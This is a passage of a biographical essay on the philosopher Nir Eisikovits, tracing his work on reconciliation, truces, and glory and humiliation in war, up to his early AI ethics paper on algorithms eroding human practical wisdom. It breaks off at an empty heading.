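# Nir Eisikovits: from political reconciliation to the ethics of AI

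## Training in law and philosophy, and a theory of reconciliation (to 2010)

Nir Eisikovits is a professor of philosophy at the University of Massachusetts Boston (UMass Boston), where he founded and directs the Applied Ethics Center. In the debate about AI, he is known mainly for arguing that the technology's chief danger is a gradual loss of human judgment and that fears of catastrophe are overblown. He came to AI after more than a decade of writing about war, especially about what it takes for enemies to reconcile once the fighting stops.

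Eisikovits, a native of Jerusalem, trained first as a lawyer. Suffolk University's faculty profile, *Nir Eisikovits*, lists a law degree from the College of Management School of Law in Israel. According to UMass Boston's profile, also titled *Nir Eisikovits*, he earned his doctorate at Boston University in 2005. He taught for a time in that university's Core Curriculum, then joined Suffolk University in Boston in 2006. He co-founded and directed a graduate program in ethics and public policy there, and stayed until he moved to UMass Boston.

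He has given a personal reason for his choice of subject. Like many Israelis, he grew up certain that his country was always searching for peace. Then the Oslo peace process collapsed, and Israelis and Palestinians began fighting again in the fall of 2000. After nearly a decade of official peacemaking, most Israelis he knew had still never met a Palestinian out of uniform. He concluded that people who called for reconciliation did not know what the word meant.

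### The problem of amnesty

His early work is on transitional justice, which covers the trials, truth commissions and other measures a society uses to deal with past atrocity or oppression. Eisikovits wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field, *Transitional Justice* (2009). A truth commission is an official body that gathers and publishes testimony about past abuses, usually without convicting anyone. Argentina, Chile and El Salvador had earlier ones, but South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which opened its hearings in April 1996 under Archbishop Desmond Tutu, became the model. It took testimony from more than 22,000 victims and witnesses and heard more than 2,000 of them in public.

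It could also grant amnesty. Perpetrators who showed that they had acted from political motives and who told everything were protected from both prosecution and civil suits, and they did not have to apologize. Dirk Coetzee, who had commanded a police unit, testified to killing the activist Sizwe Kondile and burning his body on an open fire while he and his men stood by for seven hours drinking beer. Eisikovits is openly disgusted at the thought of Coetzee going unpunished, and he asks what could justify such an arrangement.

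Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson defended the commission as an exercise in deliberative democracy, in which citizens give one another reasons that all of them can accept. Eisikovits replies that a country just leaving tyranny often lacks the habits this requires, and that a war crimes trial might provoke just as much public reasoning, so the argument does not favor commissions in particular. A second defense holds that testifying restores the dignity of victims. He finds this powerful, but points out that for some victims dignity means seeing the state punish whoever hurt them. His own defense, first set out in *Rethinking the legitimacy of truth commissions* (2006), is that a commission of the South African kind can promote sympathy between former enemies. This works only if sympathy matters to reconciliation as much as he thinks, which he wrote a book to show.

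### Two conditions

*Sympathizing with the Enemy: Reconciliation, Transitional Justice, Negotiation* is a 154-page book (UMass Boston dates it to 2009, its reviewers to 2010). In it, Eisikovits looks for a definition of reconciliation that sets a minimum standard for using the term and helps explain why particular peace efforts succeed or fail.

He sets two conditions for reconciliation. The enemies must fairly settle the formal questions between them, such as borders, land claims, citizenship and rights. They must also begin to see each other differently, which for Eisikovits means beginning to sympathize. He reaches the second condition by elimination, as he explained in a later summary, *Sympathy and Inseparability* (2012). A ceasefire is not enough, since nobody would say that the warring factions in Iraq had reconciled just because they stopped shooting for a while.

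A fair treaty is not reconciliation either, and Eisikovits's example is Israel and Egypt. Under an agreement reached at the end of the 1970s, Israel gave back the Sinai peninsula, and the two sides exchanged prisoners and sent home the war dead. Three decades almost without violence followed. Yet Eisikovits, who was five when the treaty was signed, had been to Egypt only once, for a short stay at a westernized resort in the Sinai, and had practically never talked to an Egyptian. The same was true of almost every Israeli he knew. "They simply want nothing to do with each other," he writes, in a passage quoted in Jack Russell Weinstein's review of *Sympathizing with the Enemy*. Weinstein, a philosopher at the University of North Dakota, remarks that a realist would call this peace a major victory. Eisikovits can agree, but he objects to calling it reconciliation, because a government that may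 use that word for any quiet border has no reason to try for more. He also accepts that sometimes more is out of reach and a stable ceasefire is the right goal, an idea he later developed in a book on truces.

### Sympathy, detail and generosity

Eisikovits takes the term "sympathy" from Adam Smith and uses it to mean a deliberate attempt to imagine oneself in another's place, using detailed knowledge of that person's life, before judging them. He contrasts it with affinity, which is siding with people because one shares their ideology. Affinity requires little knowledge of the people concerned. A student abroad can feel it for a guerrilla movement after reading one pamphlet. Sympathy takes more work, but it is possible despite disagreement, because the sympathizer asks what they would have done in the other person's circumstances.

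Eisikovits accepts that imagining another person's life may end in an unfavorable judgment. One may imagine the life of a serial killer and end in nausea, he says, but one may not begin there. In *Seeing Sympathy*, Alice MacLachlan (2010) gives the political example of an Israeli official who admits that he might have joined Hamas had he been born in a Palestinian camp. In admitting this, he does not approve of Hamas, but he does grant that the enemy's choices make some kind of sense and, more importantly for Eisikovits, that the enemy is a creature much like himself.

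Eisikovits expects sympathy to counter dehumanization, and the contact it requires can grow into personal and commercial ties. Sympathy also tempers what he calls absolute justice, the demand for everything one is owed whether or not anyone can deliver it. For example, he thinks Palestinian refugees may well have a moral claim to the homes they left in 1948, but Jewish families now live in many of those places, and removing them would be another tragedy. Sympathy and rights also strengthen each other, in his view. People identify more easily with someone who has the same rights as they do, and once they identify with her, they have a reason to want her to have those rights.

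All this depends on knowing in detail how particular people live, and one has to go looking for that detail. General facts about "the Palestinians" or "the Israelis" are not enough. Eisikovits puts some hope in photographs and film. To the worry that a flood of terrible images will make viewers apathetic, he answers that this happens only when the same people see the same images repeatedly. Weinstein finds this answer too easy. He says people grow used to a kind of act, so that seeing one corpse makes the next easier to look at. He adds that some viewers enjoy the suffering of people they hate, and that the theory has no safeguard against this.

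Experimental evidence gives this worry some support. In 2010 the Review of International Affairs, a Belgrade journal, published a symposium on the book in the same issue as research on truth commissions. In one of those papers, Gabriel Twose reported that students who read violent testimony from the South African commission became less willing to accept reconciliatory values. The effect was smaller when Twose presented the same stories in the context of the commission's healing purpose. Detail about suffering, then, does not produce good will by itself, and how people receive it seems to matter a great deal.

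In Eisikovits's theory, people will not look closely at an enemy's life unless something moves them to. The motive he names is political generosity, the willingness to give up vengeance, attend to the enemy's situation and offer more than the enemy could minimally expect. He asks more generosity of the victor than of the loser. An unexpected concession can also upset stereotypes and bring in support from third parties.

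MacLachlan thinks "some mystery" remains about the source of generosity, because Eisikovits explains how it leads to sympathy but not how a would-be peacemaker acquires it. Aleksandar Fatić, another contributor to the symposium, raised the related difficulty that many killers in the former Yugoslavia had been neighbors or co-workers of their victims and knew them well. Eisikovits answered both in the same issue. He regards sympathy as a virtue in Aristotle's sense, a capacity that people have to build up by practice. He argues that killings between neighbors usually follow a long campaign that trains people to see an acquaintance as a mere stand-in for a rival group. That is plausible for Rwanda and Yugoslavia, the cases he names, but it also means that propaganda overcame years of close acquaintance, which should lower one's hopes for what a few months of public hearings can do. Eisikovits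 left open whether institutions can instill generosity at all, or whether it takes a personal moral decision.

### Why not forgiveness?

Many writers on peacemaking, including Tutu, would give forgiveness the role that Eisikovits gives sympathy. He makes several arguments against them, most fully in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual case for political forgiveness is that it stops cycles of revenge, but Eisikovits argues that victims can also stop them by leaving the matter to the courts. They can also move away, as most Holocaust survivors did, or put their energy into museums and memorials.

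Eisikovits also asks who may forgive. A woman hurt in a bus bombing can forgive the bomber, and perhaps her parents can. It makes less sense for her neighbors to do it, and less still for strangers. He calls this a "fading prerogative". A national policy of forgiveness would therefore leave out much of the nation. It may also insult victims by giving them a moral task on top of their injuries. Finally, he considers forgiveness a deeply Christian idea. Judaism and Islam treat it with more reservations, so parties to a religious conflict may mean different things by the word.

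He treats forgetting more harshly. An official policy of silence leaves victims to live beside the people who tormented them, and he gives the example of Samrith Phum, a Cambodian widow whose husband's killer ran a noodle shop across the street from her house. Banning part of a state's past also builds resentment. He concedes that Mozambique chose silence after its civil war, apparently with the consent of both sides, and doesn't claim to fully answer that case. The third candidate he rejects is recognition, meaning an acknowledgment that the victims were wronged. He is gentler here because victims want recognition and often deserve it, but he objects that an endless search for a shared account of the past can itself destroy a peace.

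MacLachlan, who teaches philosophy at York University in Canada, agrees that none of the three defines reconciliation, but she objects to how Eisikovits sets sympathy against the others. To show that sympathy is best, he needs to show only that the others are neither necessary nor sufficient, yet he often writes as if they were harmful. She thinks this is because he defines forgiveness too narrowly, as a change of heart in which a victim overcomes resentment, when forgiving and asking for forgiveness can also be public acts or rituals.

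MacLachlan's best evidence comes from Eisikovits's own book. In 1997 a Jordanian soldier killed seven Israeli schoolgirls. King Hussein of Jordan visited all seven families at home, and in one house he knelt before a woman sitting on the floor, took her hand and begged for forgiveness. The visit defused a dangerous moment. Eisikovits presents it as an example of political generosity. MacLachlan agrees, but objects that Eisikovits passes over the king's reported request for forgiveness, which his listeners apparently believed he meant.

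In his reply, Eisikovits conceded the point about recognition, writing that acts of acknowledgment and sympathy reinforce each other and that the book had failed to make the connection. He did not concede on forgiveness. He argued that asking for it is different from granting it, and that the idea would lose its moral force if it became a set of public performances. The distinction is sound, and the Hussein case gives it some support, since the visit calmed tempers whether or not any of the families forgave. But the case supports MacLachlan more. If a plea for forgiveness can do so much at a moment of crisis, a theory meant to guide peacemakers should address such pleas, and in the book Eisikovits classifies this one as something else.

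### Trials and truth commissions

Eisikovits then returns to institutions. He grants that war crimes trials can end impunity, set standards for human rights and give victims a sense of civic worth, but he insists that trials "by their very nature, do not promote reconciliation." They restrict what each side learns about the other and discourage generosity. The revised version of *Transitional Justice*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain why trials restrict what each side learns. A criminal court must exclude testimony that does not bear on the indictment and let the defense cross-examine victims, so victims rarely get to tell a story from beginning to end.

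A truth commission can relax those rules. In South Africa the commissioners rose when witnesses entered, visited the sites of atrocities and took part in reburials. They presumed that the victims were telling the truth. White South Africans, most of whom had never thought a black person could have anything important to tell them, heard the victims' testimony every day on radio and television. Perpetrators also gave detailed accounts, because they risked losing amnesty if they held something back. Eisikovits thinks these features supply the knowledge and the atmosphere of generosity that sympathy needs, and he justifies letting men like Coetzee go on that basis.

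The contrast is probably too sharp. Eisikovits praises the Nuremberg court and the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda for compiling detailed records of atrocity, so trials do produce information, though seldom about ordinary lives. But he also reports that the South African commission, by concentrating on gross violations, largely overlooked workplace discrimination and the links between business and the security forces. This is the everyday side of apartheid that a sympathetic observer would want to understand. His objection to the argument from dignity also applies to his own argument, since a victim who wants to see the killer punished may not think a gain in mutual sympathy makes up for the lack of punishment.

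Klaus Bachmann compared 18 truth commissions in the same issue of The Review of International Affairs and found that only three, those of Chile, South Africa and El Salvador, contributed significantly to reconciliation, and that the balance of power after the old regime fell mattered far more. He measured reconciliation by whether former enemies were included in the new political order and whether it faced armed challenges. Eisikovits asks for much more than this, so the study does not directly test whether commissions create sympathy, but it suggests that most of them do not achieve even this more limited kind of reconciliation.

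### Smith's sympathy and Kelly's equality

Weinstein likes the book and recommends it for the classroom, but he does not think its foundation is really Smith's. Eisikovits has the sympathizer ask what *she* would have done in the other's place, while Smith makes the harder demand that she imagine being the other person. When I console a man who has lost his only son, Smith writes, I do not consider what I would suffer if I had a son who died: "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters." Weinstein adds that Eisikovits ignores the limits Smith saw in sympathy. It weakens as it moves outward from family to strangers, and Smith thought we have none for our enemies in wartime. The book also gives no role to Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer whose view we adopt toward ourselves to judge conduct fairly.

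As a reading of Smith, this seems right. It is less clear how much it damages the theory of reconciliation, since Eisikovits could drop Smith's name and keep most of the argument. But one part of the objection would still apply. If I imagine myself in my enemy's situation but keep my own upbringing and temper, I will often conclude that I would have behaved better, and become more self-righteous. The Israeli official avoids this because he imagines having been born in different circumstances, which would have made him to some extent a different person. Cases like his work because they are closer to Smith's version than to the formula in the book.

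In *Transitional Justice and Equality*, Jamie Terence Kelly (2010), a philosopher at Vassar College, accepts Eisikovits's account of reconciliation but argues that transitional justice should also aim for social and economic equality. He imagines two future children, an Israeli boy from Tel Aviv and a Palestinian girl from Gaza. Their peoples might meet both of Eisikovits's conditions while the girl still had a much poorer chance of attending a good university or starting a business. Kelly grants that enemies can reconcile on those terms. But he argues that a society that has just found the generosity to let murderers go free has a rare chance for reform, which ends once ordinary politics resumes, and he thinks it would be a waste to stop short of equality.

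Eisikovits replied that he had never meant to equate transitional justice with reconciliation. A society coming out of war may want reconciliation, justice, quiet or economic growth, and the book takes no position on which should come first. He was criticizing the lazy assumption that every transitional policy promotes reconciliation. He admitted that injustice can survive formally equal rights and that he had failed to make this clear. His claim of neutrality is slightly at odds with the book, where he sets aside several rival justifications for truth commissions and defends the commissions because they promote sympathy. He nevertheless kept to it in the revised encyclopedia entry, where he lists the aims of a transition, including compensation for victims and the repair of historical disadvantage, and shows how they interfere with one another. He argues there that peace and justice after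 war form a paradox that no argument will settle for good. Spain, for example, kept silent about the Franco years for three decades and turned to its past only when its democracy was strong enough.

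## Truces, humiliation and glory: the later work on war (2015 to 2025)

Eisikovits knew that many enemies will never meet his two conditions for reconciliation, and his next book is about what they should aim for instead. He then took up an older question, why people go to war at all, and answered it partly in terms of humiliation and the desire for glory.

### Neither war nor peace

In *A Theory of Truces* (2015), Eisikovits argues that thinking only in terms of war and peace overlooks how most conflicts subside. In a truce, the parties pause the violence by agreeing on narrow questions while leaving the rest of their dispute open. Ceasefires are the familiar kind. In *Jus Interruptus Bellum* (2017), a critical notice of the book, Thaddeus Metz also mentions agreements to limit fighting to certain times.

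Peace, in the sense Eisikovits traces to Immanuel Kant, demands much more than a truce. The parties settle all their disputes, recognize each other and replace fighting with stable legal arrangements. Kant held that a treaty which tacitly reserves grounds for a future war is only a truce, and he dismissed it as an "artifice worthy of the casuistry of a Jesuit."

In *Truces versus Permanent Peace* (2013), an essay he published in The National Interest while writing the book, Eisikovits shows how deeply American leaders had absorbed this idea. In 1917 Pope Benedict XV asked the warring powers to cease fire, reduce their weapons and accept arbitration. Robert Lansing, Woodrow Wilson's secretary of state, answered that the United States wanted a stable and enduring peace, not "a mere cessation of arms." Former president Taft added that a patched-up compromise would waste the Allies' enormous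 sacrifices, reasoning that makes a war harder to stop as more people die. Eisikovits follows David Bell, a historian of the Napoleonic Wars, in claiming that wars grow longer and more brutal when leaders will accept only a lasting peace.

His alternative is "truce thinking", the moral and psychological commitments of people who try to manage and reduce a conflict rather than end it for good. Colleen Murphy (2017) explains in *Political reconciliation, the rule of law, and truces* that truce makers focus on the immediate benefits of temporary measures, and that the theory starts from the fact that war is part of the human condition. Eisikovits thinks a truce is a better aim than peace only when a full settlement is out of reach and holding out for one would prolong the killing.

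He also insists that a truce can be worth having even if it leads nowhere. In *Truce!* (2013), a chapter that preceded the book, he complains that people treat truces as stepping stones to a permanent peace, so that staying in one too long counts as failure. Even Charles Fried of Harvard Law School, endorsing *A Theory of Truces*, praised the truce as a "tentative, imperfect first step" towards peace, which is very nearly the view Eisikovits opposes.

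### Gaza and Spain

The National Interest essay appeared weeks after Israel and Hamas, the Islamist movement that then governed Gaza, stopped a round of fighting. Many Israelis saw the truce as a lull in which Hamas would rest and rearm. Few were swayed when a leading cleric in Gaza declared it a sin to violate the agreement.

Eisikovits thinks they should have paid more attention. In 628 Muhammad and the Quraysh, the tribe that controlled Mecca, agreed on a ten-year armistice to regulate pilgrimages, and Muslim jurists have treated it as a precedent ever since. Such a truce, which they call a *hudna*, suspends the duty of jihad, usually for a set period, though most Sunni scholars accept an unlimited one when the Muslim army clearly cannot win. Saladin and the Crusaders signed eight truces in the twelfth century, and seven held. Another *hudna*, between Spain and Morocco in 1860, developed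 into a full peace agreement.

This history supports the most important point for Eisikovits's essay, that an enemy can keep a truce without giving up its ultimate aims. It is less reassuring to skeptics, because by his own account jurists permit a *hudna* when an army is weak or short of supplies, and some short ones exist mainly for rest and rearmament. Skeptics can also cite later events. Israel and Hamas fought again in 2014 and 2021. Hamas then largely held its fire for two years before its attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel and began a far deadlier war in Gaza. A defender of truces can answer that the quiet years saved lives and that nobody had a peace treaty to offer instead. But a fair assessment of a truce must also consider what each side prepares for while it lasts.

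Spain's transition to democracy suits the theory better, and Eisikovits uses it in *Truces*, an article for the journal Theoria, to show how truce thinking works in practice. After Franco died in 1975, his former officials and the opposition agreed on elections and a constitution without settling who had been right. An amnesty in 1977 kept the crimes of the civil war and the dictatorship out of court.

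Spain is also relevant to a change in Eisikovits's views. In his first book he harshly criticized official forgetting. By 2015 he was defending some of it in "Forgetting after War: A Qualified Defense", a chapter he wrote with Jack Volpe Rotondi for *Theorizing Transitional Justice* (2015), a collection they edited with Claudio Corradetti. He also guest-edited the issue of *Theoria* that included his article on truces. The issue was about the idea of peace in an age of asymmetrical war, meaning war between a regular army and guerrillas or militias.

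### The objection from just war theory

Just war theorists ask when a state may go to war, how it may fight and, in more recent work, how it should stop. When the Journal of Global Ethics ran a special section on the truces book in 2017, two contributors complained that Eisikovits had barely engaged with these theorists. Keith Breen (2017), in *Truce thinking and just war theory*, agrees that truces deserve attention but argues that a theory of truces needs principles for entering, continuing and ceasing a war. Without them, he argues, the theory gives too little guidance and may permit intolerable injustices, which Eisikovits himself wants to avoid. Breen also wants peacemakers to keep more ambitious ideals of peace in sight.

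Suppose an invader has seized a province and offers a truce. Accepting would save lives at once, but it would also give the invader time to drive out the inhabitants and bring in settlers. Whether the invaded country should accept depends partly on what it owes the people in that province, not only on how many lives a truce would save this month.

Metz is more sympathetic. He thinks Eisikovits has in effect founded a new field, the ethics of interrupting a war, which belongs beside the ethics of fighting a war and the ethics of ending one. He then tries to work out what just war principles imply for truces, which the book does not do.

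Murphy, who has written her own theory of political reconciliation, objects to Eisikovits's emphasis on the present. She thinks truces also matter because they affect the prospects of a later peace, and not only by giving people hope. She adds that, contrary to his claim, a truce can help build the rule of law. If she is right, he has understated the value of truces by separating them too sharply from the reconciliation he wrote about earlier.

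Eisikovits answered his critics in *The non-ideal theory of conflict management* (2017). He discussed the place of truces within just war theory, the tension between present and future, and whether one may make truces with particularly unsavory actors. He also presented truce thinking as a case of non-ideal theory, the branch of political philosophy about how to act when circumstances are bad and others will not do what justice requires. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a truce because it falls short of a just peace, since Eisikovits holds that demanding a just peace prolongs wars. It is a weaker answer to Breen, who accepts truces but wants a way to tell which are tolerable. Even in bad circumstances one needs a standard for comparing the options, and just war theorists have spent centuries working on one.

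### Two kinds of glory

Eisikovits begins *Glory, Humiliation, and the Drive to War*, which Cambridge University Press published online in December 2024 and in print in 2025, with an exchange between Albert Einstein and Sigmund Freud. In 1932 Einstein wrote to Freud to ask whether humanity could be freed from war. Freud replied that war has many causes, among them aggressive instincts, ideas and material interests. Eisikovits agrees with Freud and offers what he calls a partial answer, about the moral feelings that fuel fighting.

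He says in the book's *Introduction* (2024) that political philosophers have not taken glory seriously since Thomas Hobbes, with one notable exception, and that they have written little about political humiliation. The complaint is fair only for philosophers, since his own *Bibliography* (2024) lists two 2020 books on humiliation from other fields, Joslyn Barnhart's *The Consequences of Humiliation*, on status in world politics, and Ute Frevert's *The Politics of Humiliation*.

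Eisikovits goes through the reasons glory sounds old-fashioned. After the First World War, many people thought that mechanized slaughter had made the idea absurd. Guerrilla war and killing at a distance seem to leave no room for it either, and soldiers may care more about their comrades than about glory. He had already written in his Theoria editorial that drones, robots and cyberwarfare were changing what it means to fight.

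He replies that much of this skepticism confuses personal glory with political glory. In the *Iliad*, Achilles seeks personal glory, a great name for himself. Political glory, which Pericles promised in his funeral oration for the Athenian dead, comes from serving a city and sharing in its greatness. The distinction helps with some of the objections. A drone pilot has little chance of winning personal glory, but a government can still tell its citizens that the nation will be glorious if they fight. Eisikovits also separates glory as a motive from glory as an honor that others confer afterwards, because many who fight for glory never receive it.

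### Humiliation and the fear of replacement

The best-known philosophical account of humiliation is in *The Decent Society* (1996), by the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit. For Margalit, people are humiliated when others give them a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured, above all by failing to recognize them as fully human. Eisikovits considers this account important but incomplete. In his view, it leaves out how humiliation spreads, since people can feel humiliated by what happened to strangers or by a defeat long before they were born. More importantly, he thinks it leaves out the sense of being replaced, because a group that feels humiliated often believes it has lost its standing and somebody else is taking its place.

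One of his examples is a letter that Jimmy Matchette, a member of a neo-Nazi gang, wrote from an American federal prison. Matchette tells his comrades that if they fail "the west will perish", and that they hold "all the glory of victory" at their fingertips. He fears the end of a world in which people like him come first. The idea of replacement describes this fear much better than the idea of recognition does, since it would be odd to say that anyone had denied him that.

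The example also shows an advantage of Margalit's narrower account. Because he requires a sound reason, he can say that Matchette feels humiliated without having been humiliated. Eisikovits wants to explain why people fight, and for that purpose an unfounded feeling may matter as much as a justified one. He acknowledges that some humiliations are "manufactured", and his sources include *Le Grand Remplacement*, Renaud Camus's 2011 book, which gave its name to a far-right conspiracy theory about immigration. But anyone who uses Eisikovits's account to decide what a humiliated group is owed will need something like Margalit's test.

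Eisikovits's break with Margalit is also incomplete. In writing about foreign policy, he lists five ways a state can humiliate another nation: acting against it simply because it cannot respond, disregarding its history, ignoring the social and cultural realities of its people's lives, refusing to take it seriously as a party to promises, and treating it mainly as a source of resources. Most of these are failures of recognition. Replacement seems to explain why such treatment hurts so much and for so long, more than it explains what the treatment consists of.

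### How humiliation feeds the promise of glory

Eisikovits calls glory and humiliation the "two-stroke engine" of conflict. In *War's Two-Stroke Engine* (2024), the book's seventh chapter, he explains that people have often won glory by reversing a humiliation, and that they often understand humiliation as lost glory. A leader who persuades a nation that others have degraded it can therefore promise glory to whoever sets this right. Hitler staged such a reversal in June 1940. He had the railway car in which Germany signed the 1918 armistice taken from a French museum and returned to the site of the signing, and he dictated terms to the French inside it.

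Humiliation and glory do not always go together, because people can win glory for causes unrelated to humiliation. Eisikovits argues that both are also unfairly distributed, with women, children and the elderly suffering most of a war's humiliations and men enjoying most of the glory.

The 1973 Middle East war is one of his three case studies, along with the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's recent foreign policy. In June 1967 Israel had defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days and captured the Sinai peninsula. A few weeks later Shmuel Gonen, who had commanded an armored brigade there, told his soldiers, "We looked straight at death, and death lowered its eyes," and called them heroes of glory. Egyptians saw the defeat as a disgrace. On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise, and Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal.

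Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, explained in his autobiography that "the basic task was to wipe out the disgrace and humiliation" of 1967, and that it was a thousand times more honorable for Egyptians to be buried crossing the canal than to accept that disgrace. A leader who cared only about territory would hardly prefer a failed crossing to none. The aftermath also fits his explanation. By the time of the ceasefire, Israeli forces had crossed the canal in the other direction and surrounded an Egyptian army, yet Egypt still celebrates the war as a victory. Gonen, who by then commanded Israel's southern front, lost his post after an official inquiry faulted him.

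Sadat's account is not conclusive. He was writing after the crossing had succeeded, and most presidents would describe a war they had started in similarly noble terms. Egypt also had ordinary reasons to fight, since Israel held the Sinai and the canal had been closed to shipping for six years. Eisikovits can accept all this because he agrees with Freud that wars have several causes. But to show how much humiliation added, he would also have to look at humiliated states that stayed at peace, and all three of his case studies are of groups that fought.

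Sadat later made the treaty with Israel that Eisikovits had used in his first book as an example of peace without reconciliation. Many historians think the crossing made the treaty possible, because Sadat could now negotiate without seeming to surrender. If so, the pride Egypt recovered through war did more for that peace than sympathy did.

Murphy, who had criticized the truces book, endorsed *Glory, Humiliation, and the Drive to War* as a "brilliant analysis" of aspects of war that others often overlook. Eisikovits was writing its introduction in 2023, during the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that year he published a separate chapter on political humiliation and the sense of replacement. By then he was also writing about AI, and the book's bibliography includes a 2022 paper on workplace automation that he wrote with Jake Burley.

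## The Applied Ethics Center and the first work on AI (to 2022)

While he was writing about truces and glory, Eisikovits left Suffolk for UMass Boston, most likely in the fall of 2016, to set up the Applied Ethics Center. The likely date comes from UMass Boston's *Associate Professor- Ethics Center*, a November 2015 advertisement for someone to direct a "new Ethics Center" from September 1, 2016. The philosophy department wanted a scholar of applied ethics, broadly defined to include medicine, business, climate policy and technology, and preferred someone who could raise money. The advertisement names no candidate, but the post was for an associate professor, the rank Eisikovits held at Suffolk.

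One of the Center's early subjects was how societies remember their past. In the Center's podcast episode *The Confederate Monuments Debate* (2018), Eisikovits talked with the economist Glenn Loury about Civil War memorials. The previous summer, white nationalists had rallied in Charlottesville, Virginia, to defend a statue of Robert E. Lee, and one of them had killed a counter-protester. In 2020 Eisikovits published an article on five bad arguments for letting such monuments stand. The subject is close to transitional justice, since a city that argues about a Confederate general is also dealing with past oppression. Public memory was still one of the Center's two main projects in 2024, along with the ethics of emerging technologies, according to UMass Boston's *Applied Ethics Center*.

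### A techno skeptic and a techno progressive

Eisikovits told a former fellow of the Center that its work on AI began when he met James Hughes (Eisikovits and Stubbs, 2025, in *AI Ethics at UMass Boston*). He calls Hughes a "techno progressive", someone who wants to use technology for progressive social ends, and describes himself as "a bit of a techno skeptic." They got along at once and decided to work together.

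Hughes is a sociologist and bioethicist, and an associate provost at UMass Boston. According to UMass Boston's *Who We Are*, he founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005 and has directed it ever since. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to spread the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Eisikovits considers that fear overblown, though the institute Bostrom co-founded became his main partner.

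The Center and IEET planned three postdoctoral fellowships. Alec Stubbs held the first, on AI and the future of work, from 2022 to 2024. Stubbs worries that the gains from automation will go to the few people who own companies and decide what to invest in. He wants workers to own and run their workplaces, because he thinks they would use labor-saving machines to shorten the working week, whereas an employer may use them to lay workers off.

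Cody Turner took up the second fellowship, on brain-machine interfaces such as Neuralink's implants, in the fall of 2024. He studies how digital technology can extend a person's mind and how it can weaken intellectual virtues. Eisikovits describes the fellowships as lasting two years, but Turner dates his from August 2024 to August 2025, after which he joined Bentley University. The partners assigned the third fellowship to social and international conflict, the subject closest to Eisikovits's books. By 2026 UMass Boston listed Michael J. Hegarty as a postdoctoral fellow at the Center, but his work on animal and human minds does not match that theme. The partnership also produced policy papers and a podcast.

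### Earlier work with Dan Feldman

IEET's *Research built on real collaboration* dates the partnership from 2022. By then Eisikovits and Dan Feldman had been writing about AI together for some time. Feldman, a senior research fellow at the Center, is a software executive with more than 40 years in computing, including senior posts at IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. In 2021 they published "AI is killing choice and chance" in The Conversation. They also wrote "There Is No Such Thing as Robot Proofing" for Slate, which argues against the hope that people can make their careers safe from automation. The Slate essay is probably older, because it comes last in a list in UMass Boston's *The Ethics of Emerging Technologies* that otherwise seems to run from newest to oldest.

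Eisikovits and Feldman's main paper, "AI and Phronesis", appeared in Moral Philosophy and Politics in October 2022, just as the first fellowship was starting. Most of the works it cites date from 2019 or earlier and none is later than 2021, so they had evidently developed the argument before the partnership began. Hughes may still have influenced it, since they cite a 2017 article of his about algorithms in government.

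Eisikovits calls the subject of this work "AI and experience". He and Feldman argue that even if engineers and regulators solved the usual problems of fairness, AI could still change capacities people value in themselves. In a separate 2022 article, Eisikovits extended the worry to human rights. Philosophers have often based those rights on the human capacity to reason and decide, and he thinks that justification may weaken once machines decide well and fairly.

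### Suppose the algorithms were fair

"AI and Phronesis" is about statistical machine learning. A programmer gives a system many examples that people have already sorted, such as borrowers who did or did not repay, and the system finds patterns that let it sort new cases. At the time, organizations already used such systems to grant credit, evaluate teachers, predict which offenders would commit new crimes and decide which patients to refer to hospice care. Eisikovits and Feldman set superintelligence aside because they saw it as a large leap from what AI could then do.

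Most critics of these systems object that they are biased. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, for example, has described models that encode their designers' prejudices, affect people who cannot inspect them and help bring about the outcomes they predict. Eisikovits and Feldman accept this but think people can correct the bias. They point out that face recognition systems used to work best on white men, and that after a public outcry companies improved them by training them on more varied pictures. They add that an algorithm has no amygdala through which unconscious anxiety could affect its decisions.

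Face recognition is an easy example because anybody can check whether a system has recognized a face. A system that predicts crime usually learns from arrests, which depend partly on where the police chose to look, so more data of the same kind will not remove the bias. This does little to weaken their argument, because Eisikovits and Feldman only need readers to suppose that the algorithms are fair and then ask what else could be wrong.

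Eisikovits and Feldman find the answer in Aristotle, who held that a thing is good when it performs its function well, and that the human function is to use reason well. In practical life this takes phronesis, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to weigh the particulars of a situation well. People acquire it by practice. Eisikovits and Feldman concede that humans may have no function and that happiness may consist in something other than reasoning well, such as pleasure. They keep the more modest idea that people become good by making judgments repeatedly.

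Their example is a phone call asking for money for the orphans of police officers. To respond well, one has to judge quickly whether the caller is reliable and consider what other bills are due this month, how much one has already given and how this cause compares with others. Someone who gives nothing is stingy, and someone who bankrupts herself is lavish. A person becomes generous by repeatedly making these decisions well, the way a generous person would.

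Most adults do much of their judging at work, in decisions such as whom to hire or fire, whether to approve a loan and where to send police patrols. Middle management in particular gives many people practice. Companies and governments are handing these decisions to algorithms, and Eisikovits and Feldman expect the algorithms to make them well. Machine learning resembles Aristotle's account of how people learn, since the system assigns weights to the features of a case and adjusts them after each result. Eisikovits and Feldman do not think this makes the machine virtuous, because it does not act knowingly or choose an action for its own sake. But an employer could still use it in place of a person if its decisions were good enough.

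Eisikovits and Feldman conclude that people will lose the habit of judgment as the occasions for it disappear. They add that the loss may spread, so that somebody who no longer weighs particulars at the office becomes worse at weighing them at home. This step is important because without it the argument applies only to certain officials and managers, who may have plenty of other chances to practice. Eisikovits and Feldman say only that the spread "may well" happen, and they offer no evidence.

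They also worry about apps that track sleep, diet and heart rate. They suggest that these apps encourage people to take themselves too seriously just as they are losing the judgment that would correct this. They argue that practical wisdom develops through dealings with other people, in response to the possible objection that managing one's own health is a new occasion for judgment. The claim about self-importance is the most speculative part of the paper, and they acknowledge that researchers had not yet studied it rigorously.

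### The judge who resigned

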